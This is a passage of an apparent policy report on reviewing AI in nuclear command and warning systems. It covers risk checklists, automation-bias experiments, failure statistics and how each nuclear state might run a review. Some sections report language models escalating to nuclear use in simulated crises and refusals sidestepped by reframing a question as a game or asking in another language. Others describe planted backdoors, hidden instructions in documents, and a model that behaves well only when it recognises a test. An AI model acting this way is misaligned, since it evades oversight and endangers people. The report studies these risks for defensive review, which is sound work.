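| Strategic | Erosion of trust | States doubt the information they receive from one another | Which secure channels would they use in a crisis? |
| | Lack of understanding | Leaders do not know how the technology affects NC3 | How do they keep up with changes? |
| | Geopolitics | Competition leads states to deploy tools before testing them | Is there a budget for thorough testing? |
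| | Proliferation | Technology in private hands reaches hostile groups | How aware is industry of this risk? |
| | Control | Private firms gain influence over nuclear systems | Has the state assessed the resulting weaknesses? |
| | Autonomy and deterrence practices | A machine acts on misread data without a human decision | Can people intervene and override it? |
| | Situational awareness and crisis stability | Damage to warning systems leaves leaders poorly informed | Has the state clearly pledged not to attack others' NC3? |

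Bianco and Paul count 15 risks, because their report treats information uncertainty and attribution separately.

### One risk, from guardrail to evidence

The entry on malfunction can be applied to software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi writes that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude, among other things, to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

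One guardrail is that states should use such systems only in applications they have tested thoroughly. The matching question in the European Leadership Network checklist is how testers validate performance and accuracy, and which measures and benchmarks they use. A reviewer could not check an answer such as "We test it extensively."

Reviewers would first need to know how many of the test examples came from real launches, how many from harmless objects that resemble missiles, and how many from a simulator. No large-scale nuclear attack has ever occurred, so developers have to use synthetic data to represent one. A tool can score well on simulated attacks because it has learned patterns specific to the simulator. An expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed urged great care in creating and validating synthetic data.

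Reviewers could then ask for results on the kinds of input that have fooled warning systems before, including exercise data, corrupted messages and sunlight reflected off clouds. They would want separate results for how often the tool accepts false launches as real and how often it discards real ones. They would also need proof that the version in service is the one that passed the test. Estimating risk from these records would be a separate and difficult task.

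Another malfunction guardrail calls for human control, backup systems and manual procedures, and one of its questions is how robust the backups are. The evidence would be a diagram of everything the main system and its backup share, from power supplies to training data, and the record of a drill in which the crew worked without the AI. Another question on the checklist is how later fail-safe reviews use the findings of earlier ones. To answer it, a government would need a list of past recommendations and what happened to each. The United States has not published such a list for either of its own reviews.

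The remaining guardrails against malfunction are regular technology assessments within national defence reviews and a public pledge to keep unreliable systems out of NC3. The pledge is the easiest guardrail to show to other countries, but it provides the least evidence of whether a particular tool works.

### What the framework leaves out

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Bianco and Paul do not describe each state's NC3, and they say their list of risks is not exhaustive. They also exclude hypersonic missiles, partly because existing ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speeds and experts dispute how much the newer weapons would change the strategic balance.

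Other gaps would matter more to a reviewer. The checklist has no scores, thresholds or order of importance, so a state could answer every question and still not know whether to remove a tool. It also does not specify who should answer, so the officers who chose a system could assess it themselves, without the outside members and red teams that gave the Kirkpatrick committee some independence.

Many of the questions concern technology "incorporated into NC3". A state could read this phrase narrowly and leave out the conventional intelligence and targeting systems that worry Shanahan. The questions also mostly address one risk at a time, although Bianco and Paul set out to study how technologies interact. A reviewer would have to add questions about faults that several systems share, AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, and what happens when a supplier updates a model.

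### Whether people would catch the error

Most of these safeguards eventually rely on a person to notice a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could defeat them. Rejecting a correct output is also dangerous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

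Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from the nine-country survey of 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

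In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI. They think military education may explain the gap, although the experiment cannot prove this.

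The cadets' good judgement depended partly on what the researchers told them. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the source as well tested, and in 4.6 percent when they did not. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible if the description is accurate, but in a warning centre, an undeserved reputation for reliability could make trained officers more likely to accept a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Years of accurate warnings could therefore leave operators less prepared for an error.

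These results do not transfer easily to nuclear command. The cadets were students identifying aircraft in an online survey, and no nuclear operators or senior officials took part. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The experiment tested whether people followed bad advice, but not whether they missed a danger because the AI gave no warning. Both groups often kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, but the design cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. A review could best use the experiment as a model for testing real warning crews, with realistic displays and some deliberately wrong outputs.

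### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A leader's staff might also ask a language model to assess a crisis or suggest options. Two early studies, both from 2024, tested how models behave in simulated crises, though the models they used are now old. Rivera and colleagues had models control eight fictional nations. All five models they tested tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how researchers framed the scenario.

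Payne ran 21 longer games, totalling 329 turns, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action had changed was told. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

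| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from simulated accidents, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender.

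GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one, so a safety test without a deadline could have made it look restrained. Payne concludes that evaluators should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and opponent. This is directly relevant to nuclear warning, where time is always short.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because each model filled only 14 places in the tournament and one case moves a figure by about 7 points. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. The models played assigned leaders in a contest with winners and losers, and no humans played the same games for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three. The results show that a model's restraint can disappear when conditions change, but they are not enough to predict what a president would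 do after reading a model's advice.

Two studies from August 2026 widen the range of tests. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models play a country that can launch a nuclear strike without risking retaliation. Every model sees the same nine rounds of history before choosing, and the researchers change only the language. The subtitle, *Try Asking It in Japanese*, indicates that the language matters. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a simple test is therefore weak evidence that a model will not give nuclear advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. A review would need to test any model that staff use, in their own language and with the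 instructions and time limits they work under.

### Human control, or politics?

In September 2026 Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that the question of keeping a human in charge is important but too narrow. AI can influence how leaders detect a threat, interpret a warning and judge an adversary's intentions before they decide anything. It also differs from the technology that earlier reviewers examined because commercial firms largely drive its development and it affects many parts of a nuclear system at once. Developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the technology.

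Williams adds that past reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold: systems mostly behave as designed, human judgement is central, and engineers can test a technology adequately. If so, reviewers would have to reconsider how they decide that any safeguard works, rather than just add an AI chapter to an old review.

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the opposing case that politics determines whether states use nuclear weapons. It argues that no leader, least of all an authoritarian one, would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. China, for example, reserves launch authority for one person. Nuclear forces also need AI less than conventional forces do, because their targets are usually large and chosen in advance. The commentary cites a study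 of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Published requests are a limited guide to secret nuclear work, but they are some evidence against the idea that militaries are rushing to automate launch.

The commentary is less accurate about experiments. It says that models in Payne's study "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing without using a weapon.

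The two positions overlap, since AI Frontiers also expects AI to make war more likely by intensifying arms races, spreading false or misleading information, and enabling weapons that leave less time to decide. The concern about false or misleading information is very close to Williams's. The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed described the danger as "good decisions based on bad information".

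The commentary recognizes that a review of AI can achieve only so much, because better software will not remove a leader's reasons for going to war. The commentary also recommends controls on hypersonic weapons, which the European Leadership Network's framework leaves out. A review confined to AI could approve a tool that works well when its users have ten minutes, yet overlook a new missile that leaves them only five minutes.

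### Uses that could make nuclear weapons safer

A review should count the benefits of AI, starting with early warning. If Northrop Grumman's software works as intended, operators would see fewer false tracks. Agahi describes how AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. A check like the second might have helped in June 1980, when the warning displays made little sense but the cause was hard to find.

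Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct models vote on a warning, so that one model's error does not decide the result. This would help only if the models fail in different ways, so a review would again have to check whether they share data or suppliers. Shaw and colleagues also suggest that AI could help in crisis diplomacy by proposing compromises that tired officials had not considered. Shanahan expects AI to bring clear benefits with little risk in warhead safety and security, and mentions that it could help verify arms control agreements. He still thinks the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement would probably outweigh the benefits overall.

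Some uses of AI that benefit one state may threaten another. AI that tracks missiles more accurately may give leaders time to reject a false alarm, but AI that finds submarines or mobile launchers may make the state that owns them fear losing its ability to retaliate. A stricter filter for false alarms will remove more false tracks, but it may also discard a real missile. A review would have to compare how often the filter makes each kind of error with how often the crews and older software that do the job now make them.

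## How a review could measure the risk

Comparing an AI filter with the crews and software it would replace requires numbers, and American weapons engineers have long set numerical safety limits. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* traces the current standards for warheads to 1968, when Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, limited the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear detonation before a weapon received its first arming signal. The limit is one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and one in a million per accident in a crash, fire or similar event.

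Walske was partly clearing up confusion. An earlier Pentagon study had assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limits of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities without saying whether they applied to one weapon or all weapons, or to one year or a weapon's lifetime. Some figures included the chance of the accident itself, while others assumed that the accident had already happened. Reviewers of AI could easily make the same mistake if they quote an error rate without saying what it covers. For a radar that takes a reading every second, one false alarm per million readings means one about every 12 days.

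### Where the American standards stop

A safety group at Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory where Weaver works, found that too few weapons had been through accidents to show statistically whether the weapons met Walske's limits, even though the United States had recorded more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. The engineers studied how components behaved in fires and crashes, and set up a "burned board room" to show officials that parts meant to block electricity could start conducting it.

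Engineers then redesigned the weapons with barriers that isolate the detonators from stray energy. The barriers let through only an unusual signal that a short circuit is unlikely to imitate. In a fire, a part needed for detonation should fail before the barrier does. The one-in-a-million figure therefore rests mainly on knowledge of how materials behave, and only slightly on the accident record.

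The Air Force also has numerical limits for the equipment that launches or drops the weapon. The Department of the Air Force (2023) published the limits below, which apply under normal conditions, and may have revised them since.

| Unwanted event | Limit |
|---|---|
| An aircraft or missile system sends the first arming command by mistake | 1 in a million over the system's lifetime |
| A missile's motor ignites by accident | 1 in 10 million over the missile's lifetime |
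| A fault starts the full launch sequence of a ground-launched missile | 1 in a trillion over the missile's lifetime |
| An aircraft drops a bomb after the crew has unlocked the release system but not ordered a drop | 1 in 1,000 each time the crew unlocks it |
| The system authorises use by mistake | "Not applicable" |

No test could directly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a trillion, so engineers calculate such figures by multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers. If four barriers each fail one time in a thousand, and they fail independently, all four will fail together one time in a trillion.

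The lack of a number for authorisation matters most for NC3. When Air Force evaluators assess a bomber, they assume that someone has unlocked the weapon and check that the other safeguards still meet the limits. They do not estimate how often the command system might unlock it for a bad reason.

For software, the Air Force relies mainly on design rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) covers programs that handle data used to target, arm, authorise, launch or release a weapon. Independent verifiers must be able to read and audit the source code, and a program must not be able to change its own instructions. Developers set their own maximum acceptable rates for certain recoverable faults. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), officials were rewriting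 the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new version later that year.

Using rules makes sense here because software failure rates are hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a metal part will wear out or break. A program makes the same mistake every time the same conditions occur, so its failure rate depends on how often those conditions arise. Verifiers can at least look for the mistake in ordinary code. The behaviour of a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI, comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can audit those by reading them.

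The rules also apply only once an authorised person acts. Air Force officials trace each critical signal from that action, which they call "human intent", to the weapon. They do not require nuclear safety certification for aircraft mission-planning software, because an operator establishes intent by entering the target data. This makes sense for stopping a weapon from acting on its own, but it does not cover an AI tool that misleads the operator before they enter the data.

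Older American safety studies have the same gap. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) describes analyses of "unauthorized" and "inadvertent" launch. "Inadvertent" there means a launch that nobody intended, so neither analysis covers a valid launch order that follows a false warning.

The Pentagon measures the performance of NC3. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time. For the radio link between airborne launch centres and missile silos, 99 percent connectivity is graded green, and anything below 96 percent is graded red.

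These measures cover whether a genuine order gets through, the "always" half of "always/never", but not how often a false warning might reach the president. Strategic Command also redacted many of the statistical thresholds, and Hayes found no measures designed for AI. He suggests adding the rates of false alarms and missed detections, performance against hostile inputs, and the timing of exchanges between people and AI.

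### A target borrowed from nuclear reactors

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes borrowing a method from civil nuclear power, which is to calculate how likely an accident is. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features for reactors, such as several backup systems, without calculating this probability. They began to calculate it with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and expanded the work after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

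This approach is "risk-informed" because regulators use calculated probabilities to decide what needs attention. It is "performance-based" because they set a required result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The commission gives the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as one accidental launch in ten million years, where "accidental" includes escalation after a false warning. States with very different technology could accept the same limit, and would not have to rewrite it whenever AI changed.

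To check a system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts from one fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. In an invented example, an AI tool reports a nonexistent threat once every ten years. Backup systems miss one such report in 100, operators miss one in 100 of those that get past the backups, and leaders act on one in 100 of the rest. Multiplying these figures gives one mistaken strike in ten million years, so this one kind of fault would use up the whole limit. If the operators and the backups rely on the same AI summary, the operators might miss half of what the backups miss, which would raise the risk to 50 times the limit.

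Analysts can also work backward with a fault tree, starting from an unwanted result, such as a false warning reaching the president, and asking what could produce it. The tree shows which causes could produce the result alone and which only in combination. By 1996, the Pentagon was basing its studies of inadvertent launch on fault trees, so the technique would be familiar to American reviewers.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such calculations handle human behaviour and an organisation's safety culture poorly. Reactor regulators have kept some prescriptive rules and layers of backup for this reason, and Saltini and Pan would do the same for nuclear command. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human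 control guarantees.

Critics question whether a probability can usefully express the risk. Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Using Digital Twins to Navigate Uncertainty*, call probabilistic risk analysis "ill-suited" to nuclear brinkmanship because there are few past crises to learn from and leaders' biases do not fit statistical models. Hayes revives a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, that the chance of an order getting through changes by the minute during an attack, as aircraft move out of range and batteries run down. Carter concluded that a single probability would rest on too many assumptions to mean much. Risk is also easier to estimate for civil reactors, because regulators have thousands of reactor-years of operating records and designers do not usually face an enemy who adapts to each safeguard.

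The critics have the better case on the absolute number, because nobody could show convincingly that a state's risk was one in ten million per year and not one in ten thousand. But Saltini and Pan's broader goal is that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and reviewers could test this by running the same tree with the AI tool and with the system it replaces. Guesses about how a leader would react appear in both versions, so they partly cancel out unless the tool itself changes the leader's reaction.

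Pogrebna and colleagues prefer digital twins, which are virtual models that analysts keep updating with data from the real system. They tested an early prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025. A digital twin could help officials explore how a crisis might have gone if one fact had been different. It cannot supply the missing frequencies, and Pogrebna and colleagues say it does not predict the future.

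### Failures in which nothing breaks

Event trees and fault trees work best for analyzing failures, but a dangerous result can also come from parts that all work as their designers intended. For example, an AI tool might report a possible launch and correctly withdraw the report 40 seconds later. If the warning officer has already joined the emergency conference and turned away from the screen, the leaders will discuss the reported launch without knowing about the correction.

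System-theoretic process analysis, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding such cases. Analysts list the outcomes they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each step and what feedback each controller receives. For every action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. They then look for reasons this might happen, such as a delayed message or a mistaken belief about what another system is doing.

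Reviewers applying the questions to the warning officer would ask how people who have moved on to the next step learn that a report has been withdrawn. The remedy might be a spoken correction on the conference line. The method gives no probability, so reviewers cannot use it to decide which of 200 dangerous interactions to fix first. It also depends on analysts who know how crews really work.

### What a second alarm is worth

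Independence matters most in early warning, where officers check one source against another. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in a thousand. Over a billion days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. Only about one in 1,000 alarms from this system alone would therefore mean a real attack.

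Now suppose that officers wait for a second system with the same performance to confirm the alarm. If the two systems' errors are independent, both systems will detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks. Both will give a false alarm on the same day only about 1,000 times in the billion days. When both give an alarm, an attack is therefore about as likely as not.

Finally, suppose that both systems use the same AI model to interpret their data, and that when the first gives a false alarm, the second does so half the time.

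| Warning | Attacks that produce it | Peaceful days that produce it | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent alarms | 980 | About 1,000 | About 50% |
| Two alarms with a shared AI model | 980 | About 500,000 | About 1 in 500 |

The second alarm then adds almost no evidence of an attack, but the officers would see the same two alarms on their screens. Even a much weaker link between the false alarms would weaken that evidence. If a second false alarm followed the first only 1 percent of the time, the chance that two alarms meant a real attack would be about 9 percent.

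The result also depends on the political situation. In a severe crisis, officers might put the daily chance of attack at one in a thousand. The probability of an attack would then be 99.9 percent after two independent alarms, but only about 66 percent if the alarms used the shared model. An officer who did not know about the shared model would be almost certain of an attack, despite a one-in-three chance that there was none. Officers who waited for two alarms would also miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent.

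This is a numerical measure of common-cause failure. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) recommends that armed forces adopt a principle from nuclear command and avoid giving many AI systems the same vulnerability.

Reviewers should list what two warning tools share and also measure how often they fail together, because tools developed separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a missile-defence program written independently and ran each through a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Reviewers could give two AI tools the same difficult cases. If each tool fails on 10 percent of the cases and their failures are independent, both should fail on about 1 percent. A joint failure rate of 5 percent would show that their failures are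 strongly linked.

### Three million clean trials

A tool that has passed every test may still fail often enough to matter. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high its failure rate could be. If a tool fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* times *p* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

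| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

If a single failure occurs, the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below one in a million rises to about 4.7 million. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authority in the 81 years since 1945, but by the same standard, that record alone supports only the claim that the annual rate is below about one in 27.

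The table does help with event trees. A review could never test a whole command system to one in ten million, but it could test a single safeguard to one in 100 with about 300 trials. Those trials would have to present operators with the errors that get past the backup systems, since these are likely to be the most convincing. The link between two alarms would be very hard to measure in service. Showing that a second false alarm follows the first less than 1 percent of the time requires about 300 first alarms, and collecting them at a rate of one per thousand days would take more than 800 years.

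A computer running one simulated trial per second would finish three million in about five weeks. Making the trials representative is harder, because developers have to invent the attacks. A simulator that leaves out sunlight reflecting off high clouds could run for years without revealing the fault that caused the Soviet Oko system's false alarm in 1983. Testers also learn much less from three million small variations on one attack scenario than they would from three million separate events.

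Updating a model weakens the evidence further because, strictly, the count returns to zero. The Air Force allows only certified software into service, and verifiers can compare the installed copy with the certified one bit by bit. For small updates to ordinary code, engineers can often show that the critical parts have not changed, but retraining a neural network can alter behaviour throughout the model, so they would have to repeat far more of the testing. A state could stop updating the model instead, but it would gradually become outdated as other countries changed their missiles and decoys.

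A failure rate measured in testing is unreliable when inputs are hostile, because the rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the situations the tool will meet. An adversary looks for a situation in which the tool fails and then creates it. A tool that fails on one random input in a million could fail every time against an adversary who has found such an input.

### Attackers and tired crews

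Reviewers can measure how hard it is to defeat the tool with hostile inputs. A red team might record how many attempts it needed, how long it took and what it had to know beforehand. A finding that two people misled a warning tool within three days, using only public information, would be more useful to an official than a failure rate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* combines such attacks with two other kinds of test. Written by a fellow in one of the organisation's policy programmes, it proposes a standard American method for assessing AI in NC3 and in the care of warheads. Testers would measure how often a model confabulates, or confidently presents false content, under a wide range of realistic conditions. They would use data like those the model would meet in service, some of them highly sensitive,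 and would not treat a good score on a public benchmark as enough.

In the security tests, red teams would try known attacks on AI. An attacker who corrupts training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Millions of ordinary trials could miss it because none would contain the trigger. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document so that a language model follows them while summarising it. The red team would observe how both the model and the operators responded.

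The proposal also includes trials with people who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Reviewers could test the same crew at the start of a day shift and near the end of a night shift, with and without AI, and mix a few false reports into many correct ones. The trials would need a separate facility, since exercise data in the live system caused the American false alarm of 1979. They are practical because people make mistakes often enough to count. If crews accept about 10 percent of false reports, reviewers could use a hundred such reports to estimate the rate to within about six percentage points. However, the crews would know it was an exercise and might be more alert than usual.

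Officials above the warning crews need testing too, and they may make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct warnings. In a tabletop exercise reported in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), players had more confidence in human advisers than in AI tools. The policymakers in the study knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating it. Attitudes have probably changed since then, but the exercise is still a reason to measure how often officials reject correct warnings as well as how often they accept false ones.

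The Federation of American Scientists' plan would have Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices write the method. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the joint body of the defense and energy departments that approves requirements for nuclear weapons.

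This would bring AI expertise into decisions early, and the council could begin without a new law if it added the two offices through a subcommittee. But Strategic Command would help judge tools it wants to use, and the plan includes no outside reviewers like those on the Kirkpatrick committee. The Air Force is stricter about its most critical software. It requires verifiers who are independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work, and who do not show the developers their test procedures.

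### Testing whether people are in control

The Arms Control Association wants working safeguards, which depend on a definition of human control that reviewers can test. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* notes that Biden and Xi did not provide such a definition in 2024, and the Irregular Warfare Center finds that the competing powers do not agree on what meaningful human control requires in operation.

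The Air Force's software rules show that engineers can test at least part of the risk. The software normally needs two distinct human confirmations that nobody could give by accident before the final irreversible step of launching or releasing a weapon. Until launch or release, one human action must be enough to withdraw consent. Designers should also avoid a system that arms a weapon automatically unless someone intervenes.

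These rules cover only the end of the process, so the table extends them to warning and decision support and adds tests of whether people could have reached a different conclusion.

| What human control requires | Possible test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing proceeds by default | Operators deliberately do nothing | An alert moves to the next stage anyway |
| People can stop the process | An official cancels at each stage | The cancellation is slow or does not reach everyone |
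| People can check the AI's claim | Crews receive false AI reports and can open the original sensor data | Crews pass the reports on without looking |
| People have time to check | Observers time the check and compare it with the official procedure | Checking takes longer than the procedure allows |
| People can work without AI | Trainers switch the tool off without notice | The crew cannot produce an assessment |

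The timing test is probably the most revealing. If officers need four minutes to compare an AI report with the sensor data and the procedure allows three, they cannot meaningfully control the outcome, even if their government has promised that they will. A state could respond by simplifying the check, removing the tool or changing the procedure. Leaders would be harder to test because they may not take part in exercises and would be under far greater strain in a real crisis.

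### Models that belong to someone else

Reviewers need access to the model to run any of these tests. Under the Air Force's rules, developers of nuclear weapon software may use commercial products only if the source code is available and they have fully reviewed it. To prevent sabotage, they must also take precautions when obtaining the tools that turn source code into a working program, such as making "blind buys" in which the seller does not learn of the nuclear use.

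Large commercial AI models fit these rules badly. The code that runs such a model is fairly short and reveals little about its behaviour. The company usually keeps the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the training data secret. A company that installs a model on a classified military network would also know a good deal about its customer.

If reviewers can only send questions to a company's servers, they can run simple tests, but the company could change the model between tests and the reviewers could not send it secret sensor data. If the weights were on government computers, reviewers could freeze one version, run millions of private trials and search its inner workings for signs of a backdoor. Training records would help them judge whether two tools had learned from the same data. Some companies publish their weights, but few publish the full training data, so reviewers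 would often still not know whether two tools could fail from a common cause.

The United States has some relevant experience. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the National Nuclear Security Administration leads part of the government's testing of advanced commercial models for nuclear and radiological risks. Testing a tool's reliability in a warning centre is a different task, but it involves some of the same companies and skills. A government could also require access in its contracts, including advance notice of updates, the right to keep an old version, and reports of failures experienced by other customers.

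Even with complete access, reviewers might not be able to predict a model's behaviour. Tests cover only situations that the testers thought of, and an AI agent working in a live network would encounter others. The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves the same way in trials as in real use. A model that could recognise a test might behave well in every trial and differently in service. Asking the model how it would act would not rule this out, because its answer would be another test result.

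Software that only sorts missile tracks has few ways to surprise anyone in this way, but agents that defend NC3 networks or gather intelligence would have many more. For those uses, reviewers could follow the example of the Sandia engineers, who put barriers around the detonators because they could not foresee every accident. If an agent has no access to the warning displays, it cannot alter them, even if it behaves in ways its testers did not expect.

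## Who could carry out a review in each nuclear-armed state

The United States has twice found outside reviewers it trusted with its nuclear secrets. The other eight nuclear-armed states would have to start from the institutions they already have, and outsiders know little about most of those institutions.

Much of the evidence comes from workshops that NTI and two partner networks have held since October 2024 to promote fail-safe reviews. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists workshops with China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, each of which produced an agreed summary. The summaries rarely attribute a view to a named person. Because the organisers were campaigning for reviews, the objections in the summaries are more informative than the general praise.

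| State | Who checks nuclear safeguards now | Public position on AI and nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Military and laboratory specialists, with two outside reviews since 1990 | Human control over informing and executing decisions (2022) |
| France | A gendarmerie unit outside the military chain of command | Same as the United States (2022) |
| United Kingdom | A group inside the Ministry of Defence, plus an annual American review | Same as the United States (2022) |
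| China | No publicly identified body | Human control over the decision (2024) |
| India | No publicly identified body | Humans would take the decision (2026) |
| Pakistan | The Strategic Plans Division and military scientists | Endorsed a blueprint that mentions human control (2024) |
| Russia | No publicly identified review body | No clear official position |
| Israel | No publicly identified body | No clear official position |
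| North Korea | No publicly identified body | No clear official position |

### The United States

The United States has already reviewed AI in its nuclear forces, at least to some extent. Congress did not mention AI when it ordered the second fail-safe review, but the reviewers "examined the threats posed by AI, among other topics", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 workshop. Their conclusions are still secret. The workshop's participants suggested that the Pentagon could redo only the AI analysis if advances in AI since 2024 had made it outdated.

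Recent US defence acts do not appear to require such a review. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains far more on nuclear procurement than on nuclear safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' overview, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, mentions a requirement for progress reports on the B-21 bomber every six months, but no fail-safe review and no rule on AI in nuclear systems.

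Congress also dealt with military AI in the same act's provisions on cyberspace, which the Congressional Research Service outlines in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1535, which the Institute for Law & AI highlights, requires the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop reported that, under the draft text, the committee's work would include assessing whether humans could override AI through technical, policy or operational controls. That would be worth assessing for NC3, but the committee covers military AI in general and may never look at a nuclear system.

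In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed further requirements in its defence policy bill for 2027. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with standards for human judgement, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository of incident reports. The prohibited uses apparently include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. The incident reports might help nuclear reviewers more than the prohibition, because they would show how similar tools have failed elsewhere in the armed forces. The bill would also have the Pentagon prepare to use AI agents "at scale and speed", which would give reviewers more to check.

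The House Armed Services Committee's version, by contrast, would make reporting less frequent. Congress now receives a report every two years on plans for the nuclear stockpile, delivery systems and command systems. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026), the House text would change this to every four years, long enough for AI models to change completely.

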